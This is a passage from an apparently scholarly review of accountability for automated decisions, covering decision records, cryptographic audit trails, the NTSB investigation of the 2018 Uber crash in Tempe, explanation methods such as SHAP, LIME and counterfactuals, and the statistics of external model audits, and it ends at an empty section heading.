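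Kroll makes the same argument about rerunning a program to reproduce its decision. Computers are deterministic, so the same program with the same inputs and settings gives the same result. Even a program that uses random numbers can be reproducible if its designers store the starting value used to generate them. Kroll calls it "malpractice" to build a system that cannot reproduce its results when it should.

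Kroll's argument is stronger on records than on understanding. He concedes that learned models are generally hard to understand mechanically and that mathematics limits what anyone can establish by analysing software. A bank could replay a model with 300 variables perfectly and still not know why a recent move counts so heavily. The bank would still have to answer for choosing a model it could not explain, and it could no longer present the opacity as something it had not chosen.

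### Records of the organisation

Many of the choices Kroll wants to examine never appear in a decision record. Cobbe and her co-authors propose "reviewability", which means keeping suitable records of the whole process, from the first proposal for a system to any later investigation. They take the idea from English administrative law. A court reviewing a public body's decision generally asks whether the body reached it properly, not whether the outcome was right. For example, it checks whether the body considered all the relevant information, ignored the irrelevant and got its facts right. A judge who doesn't understand the model can still check much of this by looking at the variables its designers selected, the training data and the inputs in the case.

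At the bank, the records would include the minutes of the meeting that set the limit at 20 percent, the contract with the provider, and the test results for models that the developers discarded. Organisations often lack such records because nobody thought anyone would need them, which Cobbe and colleagues call unwitting opacity.

They recommend working out beforehand who is likely to ask questions and what those people will need, rather than keeping everything. Huge archives are expensive, expose personal data and can make the one document that matters hard to find, while incomplete records may mislead people about where the problem lies. This approach is sensible, but it lets the organisation that may later come under scrutiny choose much of the evidence.

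A more specific list of documents comes from Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, who designed an internal audit for companies to carry out before they release a system. It has five stages:

- **Scoping.** The product team supplies its requirements and a statement of the principles it means to follow. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its social impact.
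- **Mapping.** The auditors draw up a list of who worked on what and a map of the development process. They review the existing design documents, interview the engineers and begin a ranked list of ways the system could fail.
- **Artifact collection.** The auditors check which documents exist and gather them, including datasheets (descriptions of the training data) and model cards (summaries of a model's intended use and measured performance).
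- **Testing.** The auditors record their attempts to make the system fail, and chart each risk by its likelihood and severity.
- **Reflection.** Auditors and engineers agree on a plan to reduce the risks. A design history file collects the documents, and a summary report gives the findings.

Raji and colleagues call the resulting documents a "transparency trail". One of their hypothetical examples, a tool that screens families for child abuse, shows how the trail could be useful after a harm. The list of possible failures would include a false alarm, which could separate a family that might have recovered, and a missed case, which could leave a child injured or dead. An agency with that list in its files could hardly claim later that nobody had foreseen the danger. But the company's own staff write these documents, and outsiders may never see them.

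### Proving which model made the decision

A bank under investigation could also hand the auditor a better-behaved model than the one it used. A cryptographic commitment makes such a swap detectable. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, known as its fingerprint. Changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, and with a sound hash function nobody has a practical way to construct a different file with the same one. The bank and the auditor could proceed as follows:

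1. Before launch, the bank computes the fingerprint of its model file and publishes it with the date.
2. At each decision, the bank signs a record containing the inputs, the estimate and the model's fingerprint. It gives the applicant the estimate and a fingerprint of the record.
3. After a complaint, the auditor receives the model file in confidence, computes its fingerprint and compares it with the published one.
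4. The auditor replays the disputed decision on that file, along with a random sample of others.

A match in the third step shows that the bank handed over the file it committed to. The bank might still have committed to one model and used another, but the replays make this much less likely, because a different model would be very unlikely to produce the same estimates in hundreds of cases. The bank also cannot quietly change the old estimates, since applicants have copies.

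Short entries are easy to guess from their fingerprints. For the threshold, anyone could compute the fingerprints of all the whole percentages from 1 to 100 and see which one matched. The bank therefore appends a long random number to the threshold before computing the fingerprint, and reveals that number only to the auditor.

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) describes a prototype that produces a signed record for each credit decision. The prototype arranges the records' fingerprints in a Merkle tree, where each higher fingerprint is computed from a group of those below it. With 32 branches at each level, three levels are enough for 10,000 records. An auditor can confirm that a record belongs to the set by checking a short path to the top of the tree, without downloading the other records.

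The prototype handled about 4,120 records a second with 32 processes running in parallel. The paper also gives a single-process time that works out at about 82,000 records a second, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure, but even the lower rate would be ample for most lenders. However, the applicants were synthetic, and the design assumes that whoever issues the records is honest. If the bank signs a false entry, the signature will still be valid, because it can show only that nobody has altered the entry since the bank signed it.

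With a zero-knowledge proof, the bank can convince an auditor that the model with the published fingerprint produced this estimate from these inputs, without revealing the model's parameters. This could help in disputes like the one over the Houston teachers' scores, although a teacher would still not learn whether the secret equations were sensible or the pupils' test results were correct.

Producing such a proof takes a lot of computing time, because the bank has to translate every step of the model's arithmetic into a form suitable for proof. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that their system could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Many current language models are far larger. A conventional lending model needs much less arithmetic, so proofs are more realistic there.

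### When a replay gives a different answer

Banks have begun testing language models for advising customers. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage. The customer follows the advice, and the bank's underwriters later find the mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income. To investigate, the bank has to know which model version was in use, what standing instructions it had, which settings controlled its answers, and who had approved them. According to the paper, this information is often scattered across an organisation's configuration files, engineering logs and emails.

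Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail, a dated sequence of entries in which any later alteration is detectable. The trail records technical changes and the approvals and exceptions behind them. They also wrote software that adds such a trail to common development tools. The software shows that this recording is feasible, but their cases are invented, so it remains unclear whether such a trail would settle a real dispute.

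Even a complete audit trail may not make it possible to replay a decision. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and the software usually picks one at random. Storing the starting value for the random numbers helps but is sometimes not enough, because computers round their results and the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, in ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. A server that processes many customers' requests together may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests there are. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that word.

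Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times with random choice switched off and got 80 different answers. When they rewrote the calculations so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were the same, though the model ran more slowly. This supports Kroll's view that engineers can remove irreproducibility if they accept the tradeoffs.

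If the model can give different answers to the same prompt, the bank should store the exact answer, since it may never get that answer again. An investigator can still rerun the prompt many times. If the model recommends refusal in 60 runs out of 100, the reruns show that the outcome depended partly on chance, but they cannot show why the original run recommended refusing this applicant.

A deployer that rents a model over the internet holds no copy of it, so it cannot replay a decision once the provider withdraws that version, however good its logs are. The AI Act will require logs to be kept for six months, but the provider may withdraw the model before then. The deployer can record the exact version instead of a general product name, and can insist on a contract that gives investigators access to old versions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in November 2025 to preserve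 the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That keeps a replay possible in principle, but a bank or a court would still need Anthropic to run the old model for them.

There is little evidence of what developers record in practice, and the evidence available is discouraging. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 85 machine-learning projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. All of them showed some concern for matters such as privacy, fairness or explanation, but developers commonly logged their models' accuracy and not measures of these matters. Of 5,733 calls to software specialised for these matters, 89.3 percent concerned privacy and only 2.1 percent fairness.

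Projects chosen for their interest in the subject probably log more than others, so the gap may be wider elsewhere. On the other hand, code shared on GitHub is a poor guide to what banks keep in their own systems. The accompanying survey of practitioners drew 22 responses, a response rate of 0.8 percent.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system. A human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, could reconstruct the last seconds because the car had stored what its sensors detected and how the software classified it. The NTSB's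 *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
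| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It normally predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions every time the classification changed. She was moving across the road the whole time, so each change removed evidence of her movement from the prediction. The software treated unknown objects as stationary and generally expected a vehicle or bicycle to follow its lane. Its designers had not included crossing the road away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals.

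At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, or about 0.71 g, although police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. If avoiding a collision required more than the system's limits allowed, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, without warning the operator. It then braked up to its limit only if this would prevent the collision. If hard braking could only soften the impact, the system was designed to sound an alarm and slow down gradually instead.

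The alarm therefore sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman. The operator took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left, and the car struck her at 39 miles per hour. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car swerve or brake violently.

The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and a search of the log would have found no malfunction because the braking system had followed its design. To judge that design, investigators had to ask what else could have stopped the car. Volvo's own emergency braking might have, but Uber switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an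 interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested the standard car on a track with a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

Uber also simulated the crash with software from September 2018. In simulation, this newer version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This tested a fix rather than replaying the original decision, which would have required the software that was in the car that night.

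Investigators established the operator's part in the crash from other records. She told them that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators flag unusual events, but the tablet's log showed no activity at the time. Records that police obtained from video-streaming companies showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. A camera inside the car showed her looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

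Investigators relied largely on interviews, personnel files and policy documents to learn why nobody at Uber had stopped the operator from using her phone. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Its cameras could reveal phone use, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed hers. The company had no safety division or safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in safety. Uber also knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks, because it trained its operators for this, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

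The investigators depended heavily on Uber for evidence. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, shows that Uber supplied the data summary and the playback of the sensor data. The group that examined the automation consisted of one NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group and a Volvo director. Volvo's recorders confirmed the data on the car's movements but held no record of the classifications. The NTSB raised no suspicion of tampering. If Uber had lodged fingerprints of the log with an outsider during the trip, investigators could have checked for themselves that nobody had changed it afterwards.

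The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision among the contributing factors and traced them to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board does not assign blame or liability, and US law bars using its report as evidence in a civil suit for damages.

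## What explanations of a single decision can show

When a replay shows that a refusal came from the learned function, investigators need a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method computes afterwards. There are three main families of these explanations. Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the output. A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have changed the decision. Influence functions estimate how much each training example affected the output.

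A rule simple enough to check by hand shows how explanation methods behave. Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income of at least $30,000 or savings of at least $50,000, and refuses an applicant with an income of $20,000 and savings of $10,000. The rule is fully known, so if two explanations of the refusal differ, the difference comes from the methods.

### Dividing the refusal among the inputs

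Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, one of the most common attribution methods. It uses a formula from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. In SHAP the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for a comparison person. The method starts from the comparison person's values, replaces them one at a time with the applicant's, and records how much the output changes at each step. Because the effect of an input can depend on which others have already changed, the method averages over every possible order. The share of input *i* among *M* inputs is:

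φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the others have the comparison person's. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* change before *i* does.

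Let approval count as 1 and refusal as 0, and compare the applicant with someone who has an income of 40 and savings of 60. If income changes first, it falls to 20, but savings of 60 still earn approval. The output drops to 0 only when savings fall to 10, so savings account for the whole drop. In the other order, income does. Each input therefore gets half. Other comparison people produce other answers:

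| Comparison person's income and savings | Decision on that person | Income's share | Savings' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 60 | Approved | −½ | −½ |
| 40 and 10 | Approved | −1 | 0 |
| 20 and 60 | Approved | 0 | −1 |
| 25 and 45 | Refused | 0 | 0 |

All four rows are correct for the same rule and the same applicant. They differ because each compares the applicant with a different person. The first three explain why the lender treated the two people differently. In the last row the lender refused both, so there is no difference to explain.

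SHAP normally averages over a reference group instead of using one person. If three-quarters of the group have an income of 40 and savings of 10, and the rest have an income of 20 and savings of 60, income gets −0.75 and savings −0.25. If the proportions are reversed, income gets −0.25 and savings −0.75.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of shares satisfies three conditions. The shares must add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output. An absent input must get no share. And if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share must not fall. The proof takes as given how the method fills in the inputs that have not yet changed, which depends on the comparison. Every row of the table satisfies all three conditions, so the proof does not settle which attribution is right.

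Filling in the unknown inputs is also difficult in practice. Lundberg and Lee's method ideally averages the model's output over people who share the values already known. Because this is hard to compute, a common shortcut draws the remaining inputs independently, which can create impossible people, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years in the same job. There are also too many sets of inputs to consider them all (about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 inputs), so the software samples them.

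None of this is necessary for a model that adds up points for each input. In such a model, an input's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that input minus the reference group's average. The shortfalls in the earlier example of an American credit notice were therefore Shapley values, and the two comparisons that Regulation B's commentary accepts use two different reference groups.

### Fitting a simple model nearby

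LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues developed, is the main example in Babic and Cohen (2023), *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*. It generates many variations on the applicant, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. It chooses the simple model *g* that minimises:

Σ π(z) [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

Here *f* is the original model and *z* is a variation. The weight π(z) is larger for variations closer to the applicant, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation.

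The result for the lender's rule depends on how far the variations extend. If incomes range from 15 to 25 and savings from 5 to 15, the lender refuses everyone, and the fitted model gives neither input any weight. If incomes range from 5 to 35 and savings from 0 to 20, only income changes the outcome, so it gets all the weight. With a wide enough range, both inputs matter. Babic and Cohen point out that mathematics does not determine how to measure closeness or complexity, or which models count as simple.

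Lundberg and Lee found that with a particular set of weights and no complexity penalty, LIME's calculation returns Shapley values. With LIME's usual settings, the shares don't necessarily add up to the model's output.

### Finding the nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed searching for the smallest change to a person's data that would produce a different result. If *x* is the applicant's data and *y′* the desired output, the computer looks for the new data *x′* that minimise:

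λ [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving far from the applicant. The computer raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance as a starting point:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much input *k* varies by taking the median of people's distances from the median value. Dividing by it makes a given change count for less if people differ widely on that input. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs.

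The refused applicant has two simple counterfactuals. The lender would have approved an income of 30 with the same savings, or savings of 50 with the same income. Both are true, and which is nearer depends on how the inputs are scaled. If the median absolute deviation is 20 for both inputs, the distances are 10/20 = 0.5 for income and 40/20 = 2 for savings, so the income counterfactual is nearer. If the deviations are 5 for income and 50 for savings, the distances are 10/5 = 2 and 40/50 = 0.8, so the savings counterfactual is nearer.

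A poorly chosen distance can produce impossible suggestions. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They then searched for changes that would give an average prediction for a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With an unscaled distance, the search produced a grade average of 8.4, far above the top of the scale. With the scaled distance, the grade average stayed the same and the exam score rose to 34.9.

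For two Black students, the counterfactual changed their race to white as well as raising the exam score, which is direct evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students came from the same network but left race unchanged, so a counterfactual that doesn't change race is not evidence that race had no effect on the prediction.

### Tracing an estimate to past borrowers

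Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate how a model's output would change if one example had been missing from the training data. They avoid the cost of training the model again. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average error, or loss, over *n* examples. Removing example *z* shifts that minimum slightly, and the estimate for applicant *x* shifts with it:

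change in f(x) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) describes how the loss on the removed example changes with each parameter. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it reflects how strongly the data constrain the parameters. ∇f(x) describes how the applicant's estimate changes with each parameter.

Suppose a bank's estimate for people who have just moved is the default rate among 100 earlier borrowers who had also just moved. If 23 of them defaulted, the estimate is 23 percent. With squared error as the loss, the formula predicts that removing one defaulter changes the estimate by (0.23 − 1)/100, a fall of 0.77 percentage points. The exact new estimate is 22/99, a fall of 0.78 points. Removing four defaulters brings it to 19/96, or 19.8 percent, below the bank's limit of 20 percent. If those four had merely paid a month late, the applicant could argue that the refusal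 resulted from how the bank defined a default.

This is the only one of the three families that uses the training data, and it needs the most access because the calculation requires both the parameters and the training examples. It is also less reliable for large neural networks. Their training often stops short of an exact minimum, and because *H* has a row and a column for every parameter, engineers have to approximate *H*. The formula also assumes a small change, so it may fail to predict the effect of removing thousands of examples.

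### When an attribution is no better than a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a feature's attribution may provide no basis for concluding how a change in that feature would have changed the estimate. An applicant who learns that debt added 5 percentage points to the estimate will probably still conclude that less debt would have lowered it.

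Dividing the difference between a model's estimate and the average estimate among its inputs does not show how the estimate would change if an input changed. Suppose a model's only input is debt. An applicant who owes $20,000 gets an estimate of 23 percent, and the average in the reference group is 18 percent. The shares have to add up to the difference, so debt gets +5 percentage points. The calculation uses only those two percentages, so debt gets the same share whether the estimate rises or falls as debt goes from $19,000 to $21,000.

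The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the model's output for the applicant minus its average output for the reference group. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the same share as it would if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from a reference point to the applicant. The theorem does not cover LIME or counterfactual explanations.

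It also has two conditions. First, the input must be able to vary around the applicant's value, and some of the reference data must lie outside the range in question. Second, the type of model must be able to behave in either of the ways under consideration near the applicant while taking various simple shapes elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

Suppose that someone uses the attribution to decide whether the estimate rises or falls with debt near the applicant. Specificity is the probability of recognising a rising model, and sensitivity is the probability of recognising a falling one, each in the worst case. Under the theorem's conditions:

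specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat the coin.

Because the result describes the worst case, someone who knows that the model is linear can still rely on the attribution, and trained models might behave better than the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues give some evidence against the second possibility. In a family of very simple curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution contradicts the slope more than a quarter of the time, and in their experiments with trained networks, SHAP also performed close to guessing.

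Their alternative is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model repeatedly. Suppose the question is whether an input has any effect of size ε or more within a range δ, and the output never changes more than *L* times as fast as the input. A test with *n* random queries can avoid false alarms entirely and detect a real effect with probability:

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For a change of 0.01 in the output within a range of 0.05, with *L* = 1, this is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, or about 92 percent after five queries. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for ten inputs. But many disputes are about a much narrower question, such as whether an income of 30 would have been enough, which someone with access to the model can answer by entering 30 and looking at the result.

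### Contesting a decision without opening the model

A counterfactual explanation states how a model's decision would have changed if the input had been different. Much of its appeal is that it is a claim about the model itself, so anyone who can run the same version can check it. Wachter and colleagues argue that an explanation should above all help the person act. Some neural networks have more than ten million parameters, while human working memory holds about seven items, so a meaningful account of such a network's logic may not exist. Even without one, an applicant can use the statement that the bank would have approved the loan if there had been no default on record.

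The argument for counterfactual explanations is strongest when a decision may rest on wrong data. A person has the right to correct inaccurate records, but a company may hold tens of thousands of items about them. Without an explanation, they would have to check every one. A counterfactual shows them an item that affected the decision. It also reveals no source code, parameters or data about other customers, so the company has less reason to invoke trade secrecy.

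Wachter and colleagues' method treats the inputs as independent of one another, which is a sensible assumption for finding errors, even though income, age and debt tend to move together. If a default on an applicant's record belongs to someone else with the same name, correcting it changes that entry and leaves the applicant's income and debt as they were. The relevant comparison is therefore with what the model would have returned if only that entry had been different.

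Wachter and colleagues want companies to provide counterfactual explanations on request for every automated decision, favourable or not, even if a human took part. They recommend giving several different counterfactuals, since a single one might mention only an accurate fact that the applicant cannot change. A company could also promise to approve anyone who meets the stated conditions within a certain time. It should compute the counterfactuals when it makes the decision or keep a copy of the model.

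### Who chooses the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the ambiguity of explanations matters most when the two sides have opposing interests, because the side giving the explanation chooses among the possible ones. A bank is in this position when it explains a decision to an applicant who may take it to court. An engineer looking for a fault in a model has less reason to worry, since the colleague who explains the model's outputs wants the same thing.

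A bank can hide its mistakes without lying when it explains a refusal. In the earlier example of a replayed refusal, any one of three changes would have reversed the decision: removing the default, entering the applicant's real income instead of zero, or lengthening the applicant's time at the current address to five years. If the default belongs to someone else and faulty code produced the zero, citing either of the first two changes would expose a mistake, but citing the third would give the applicant nothing to contest. The bank could cite only the third and truthfully defend it as the change with the largest effect.

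Bordt and colleagues list the choices available to whoever supplies the explanation, including the method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself. In a standard German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every person. When they compared two types of model, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one also worked for the other. An outside expert can rule out absurd methods, but usually cannot prove that one reasonable explanation is more correct than another. According to Bordt and colleagues, a complicated model generally has no single true reason for its output.

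They add that checking an explanation against the model requires permission to query the model, and that an examiner with this permission should ignore the bank's explanation and test the model directly. This argument is convincing when applied to regulators, and it fits the finding of Bilodeau and colleagues about repeated queries. It is less convincing when applied to applicants, who normally cannot query the model and for whom one true counterfactual may be the only clue to a wrong entry. A rule could help applicants by taking the choice of explanation away from the bank, for example by requiring it to disclose every recorded item whose correction would reverse the decision.

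Under Kareem and Çeliktaş's 2026 proposal for signed decision records, an institution such as a bank would publish a diagram before using a model. The diagram would show how the inputs affect one another and the decision, and mark which paths the institution considers legitimate. A bank might accept a path from gender to the decision through debt, for instance, but not a direct one. Each record would contain the diagram's fingerprint, so the bank could not redraw the diagram after a complaint.

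The method then measures how many decisions would change if gender acted only through the forbidden paths. In a test on synthetic applicants with direct discrimination built in, the figure was 43 percent. When the diagram left out the direct path, the figure fell to 1.2 percent, the same as in a version of the test without built-in bias. Committing to a diagram early stops the bank from choosing a convenient one afterwards, but someone independent still has to check it.

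### Reasons and rationalisations

Babic and Cohen object that an explanation produced after a decision is not the reason for the decision. A method such as LIME builds a second, simpler model that imitates the original. A perfect imitation would be the same model, so the simpler model must be wrong somewhere, and the explanation a person receives describes that simpler model.

In one example, a fictional law school uses a neural network to select students based on their undergraduate grades and entrance exam scores. A straight line approximates the network well for typical applicants. For an exam score of 175, however, the line puts the required grade average at about 3.0, while the network requires about 3.4, so an applicant who relied on the line as an explanation would aim too low.

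LIME would normally fit a new line for each applicant, which should reduce such errors. Babic and Cohen think this makes matters worse, because the school then gives applicants different formulas even though it judged them all with the same network. They compare an applicant to a man whose date turns him down for being under six feet tall, and who later learns that the date is seeing someone shorter. They call such explanations "insincere-by-design" and would accept some loss of accuracy, where necessary, for a model that people can read directly.

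The objection is strong against LIME but weaker against counterfactuals, which do not imitate the model. The lender's actual rule would have approved the applicant with an income of 30. Giving different people different explanations is not necessarily insincere either. Someone with an income of 29 and no savings narrowly fails one part of the lender's rule, while someone with no income and savings of 49 narrowly fails the other. The objection still applies in that a true statement can mislead about the reason for a decision. An applicant who hears only about income may take a second job without learning that more savings would have been enough.

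### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Even a faithful explanation identifies only an input that changes the model's output, and that input may be unrelated to what is being predicted. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief but has nothing to do with whether the person is trustworthy.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* describes how SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations can all give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical link to the outcome but help a model correct for noise in another input. Suppose that people's card balances are typically $500 higher just before payday. Two borrowers normally owe $2,000, but one applies just before payday, so that borrower's file shows $2,500. A model that has learned to subtract $500 from balances recorded before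 payday gives both borrowers the same estimated risk of default. The application date is unrelated to default, but changing it changes the model's estimate, so an explanation that gives the date weight describes the model correctly. A reader would be mistaken to conclude from that explanation that people who apply before payday are more likely to default.

The true cause may also be missing from the data. Bordt and colleagues imagine a diagnostic model trained on facts such as age and blood pressure. An explanation may attribute a patient's predicted disease to age when the actual cause is smoking, which nobody recorded.

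The difference matters most when people use an explanation as advice. Suppose a bank truthfully tells an applicant that it would have approved the application if their income had been higher, and the applicant changes career to earn more. If the model also penalises people who have recently started a job, the bank may refuse again, because the counterfactual assumed that time in the job would stay the same. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest computing the effect of such changes in combination. That requires knowing which changes occur together in the applicant's life, which no one can learn by querying the model.

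## What testing a model from outside can prove

An auditor with only black-box access to a lending model can submit thousands of applications and learn how the model treats whole groups, which no explanation of a single refusal reveals. But the auditor sees only a sample of the model's behaviour and has to infer the rest, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many cases the audit covers and how the auditor chose them.

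### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur propose running an audit as a statistical test. The auditor first turns the requirement into a number. For example, a regulator might let a bank's approval rates for men and women differ by at most 5 percentage points. The null hypothesis is the presumption that the evidence has to overturn. If the auditor presumes that the bank complies, a false positive means accusing a bank that complies, and a false negative means missing a violation. The significance level limits the risk of a false positive, usually to 5 percent. The test's power is the probability of catching a real violation, so a test with 80 percent power misses one violation in five.

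The presumption matters most when data are scarce. If the auditor presumes compliance, the bank gains by handing over as few records as possible, because a small sample rarely overturns that presumption. If the auditor presumes a violation, the bank has a reason to supply enough data to clear itself. Cen and Alur think the right presumption depends on the context.

A test that fails to reject a presumption does not prove that the presumption is true. Suppose a bank's true approval rates are 50 percent for men and 40 percent for women. An audit of 100 men and 100 women would miss the difference about seven times in ten, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the rates are equal. Cen and Alur see a related problem in New York City's rules for automated hiring tools. The rules call for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant", but if the auditor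 presumes that a tool is fair, and it is, more data will not produce a significant result.

In American disparate impact cases about employment, the claimant must first show unequal outcomes. If the employer then shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need, the burden of proof returns to the claimant, as Cen, Goyal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*. The claimant must prove that the employer could have used a less discriminatory alternative that works about as well. Black-box queries can help to show unequal outcomes, but proving that an alternative exists seems to require training another model, and few claimants have the money, data or expertise for that.

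Cen and colleagues suggest a way to prove that a less discriminatory model with similar accuracy exists without building it. The claimant trains as few as seven small models, fits a curve showing the best available trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment, and extrapolates it to a model as large as the disputed one. If the disputed model falls well short of the curve, a less discriminatory alternative should be possible. The claimant would still need the other side to provide a small sample of the training data and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data used to train it. The experiments used only synthetic data, so it is unclear how well the method would work in a real dispute.

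### How many cases an audit needs

To tell two approval rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ apart, an auditor needs roughly this many people in each group:

n = [ 1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5 percent, and 0.842 to a power of 80 percent. For rates of 0.5 and 0.4, the formula gives 388 people per group. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number, so telling 0.5 from 0.45 takes about 1,565 people per group.

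Small groups are harder to audit. If a group makes up 2 percent of applicants, an auditor has to collect about 19,400 records to find 388 of its members. Comparing the group with all other applicants, instead of with 388 of them, reduces the total to about 9,900, which may still be more than a small lender has.

An auditor who can query the model can make up for a shortage of real applicants by inventing some, but the results then describe the invented population. If the invented members of one group have unrealistically low incomes, the audit may find a gap between groups that does not exist among the bank's real customers, or hide one that does.

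Auditors also tend to test for more than one thing. If a bank treats everyone alike and an auditor runs 20 independent comparisons at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. A stricter level for each comparison solves this but requires more data. Cen and Alur warn that the problem is worse when nobody knows in advance how many audits there will be.

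An auditor who finds no failures in 300 random cases still cannot rule out a failure rate of about 1 percent. At a bank that handles 100,000 applications a year, that rate would mean about 1,000 failures a year. If a model fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 random cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 random cases without a failure.

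Results from random sampling hold only for cases resembling the sample. A rare combination of inputs may cause a failure that random sampling almost never finds. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can establish how a black-box model behaves in general unless the auditor makes further assumptions about it.

### Changing one attribute at a time

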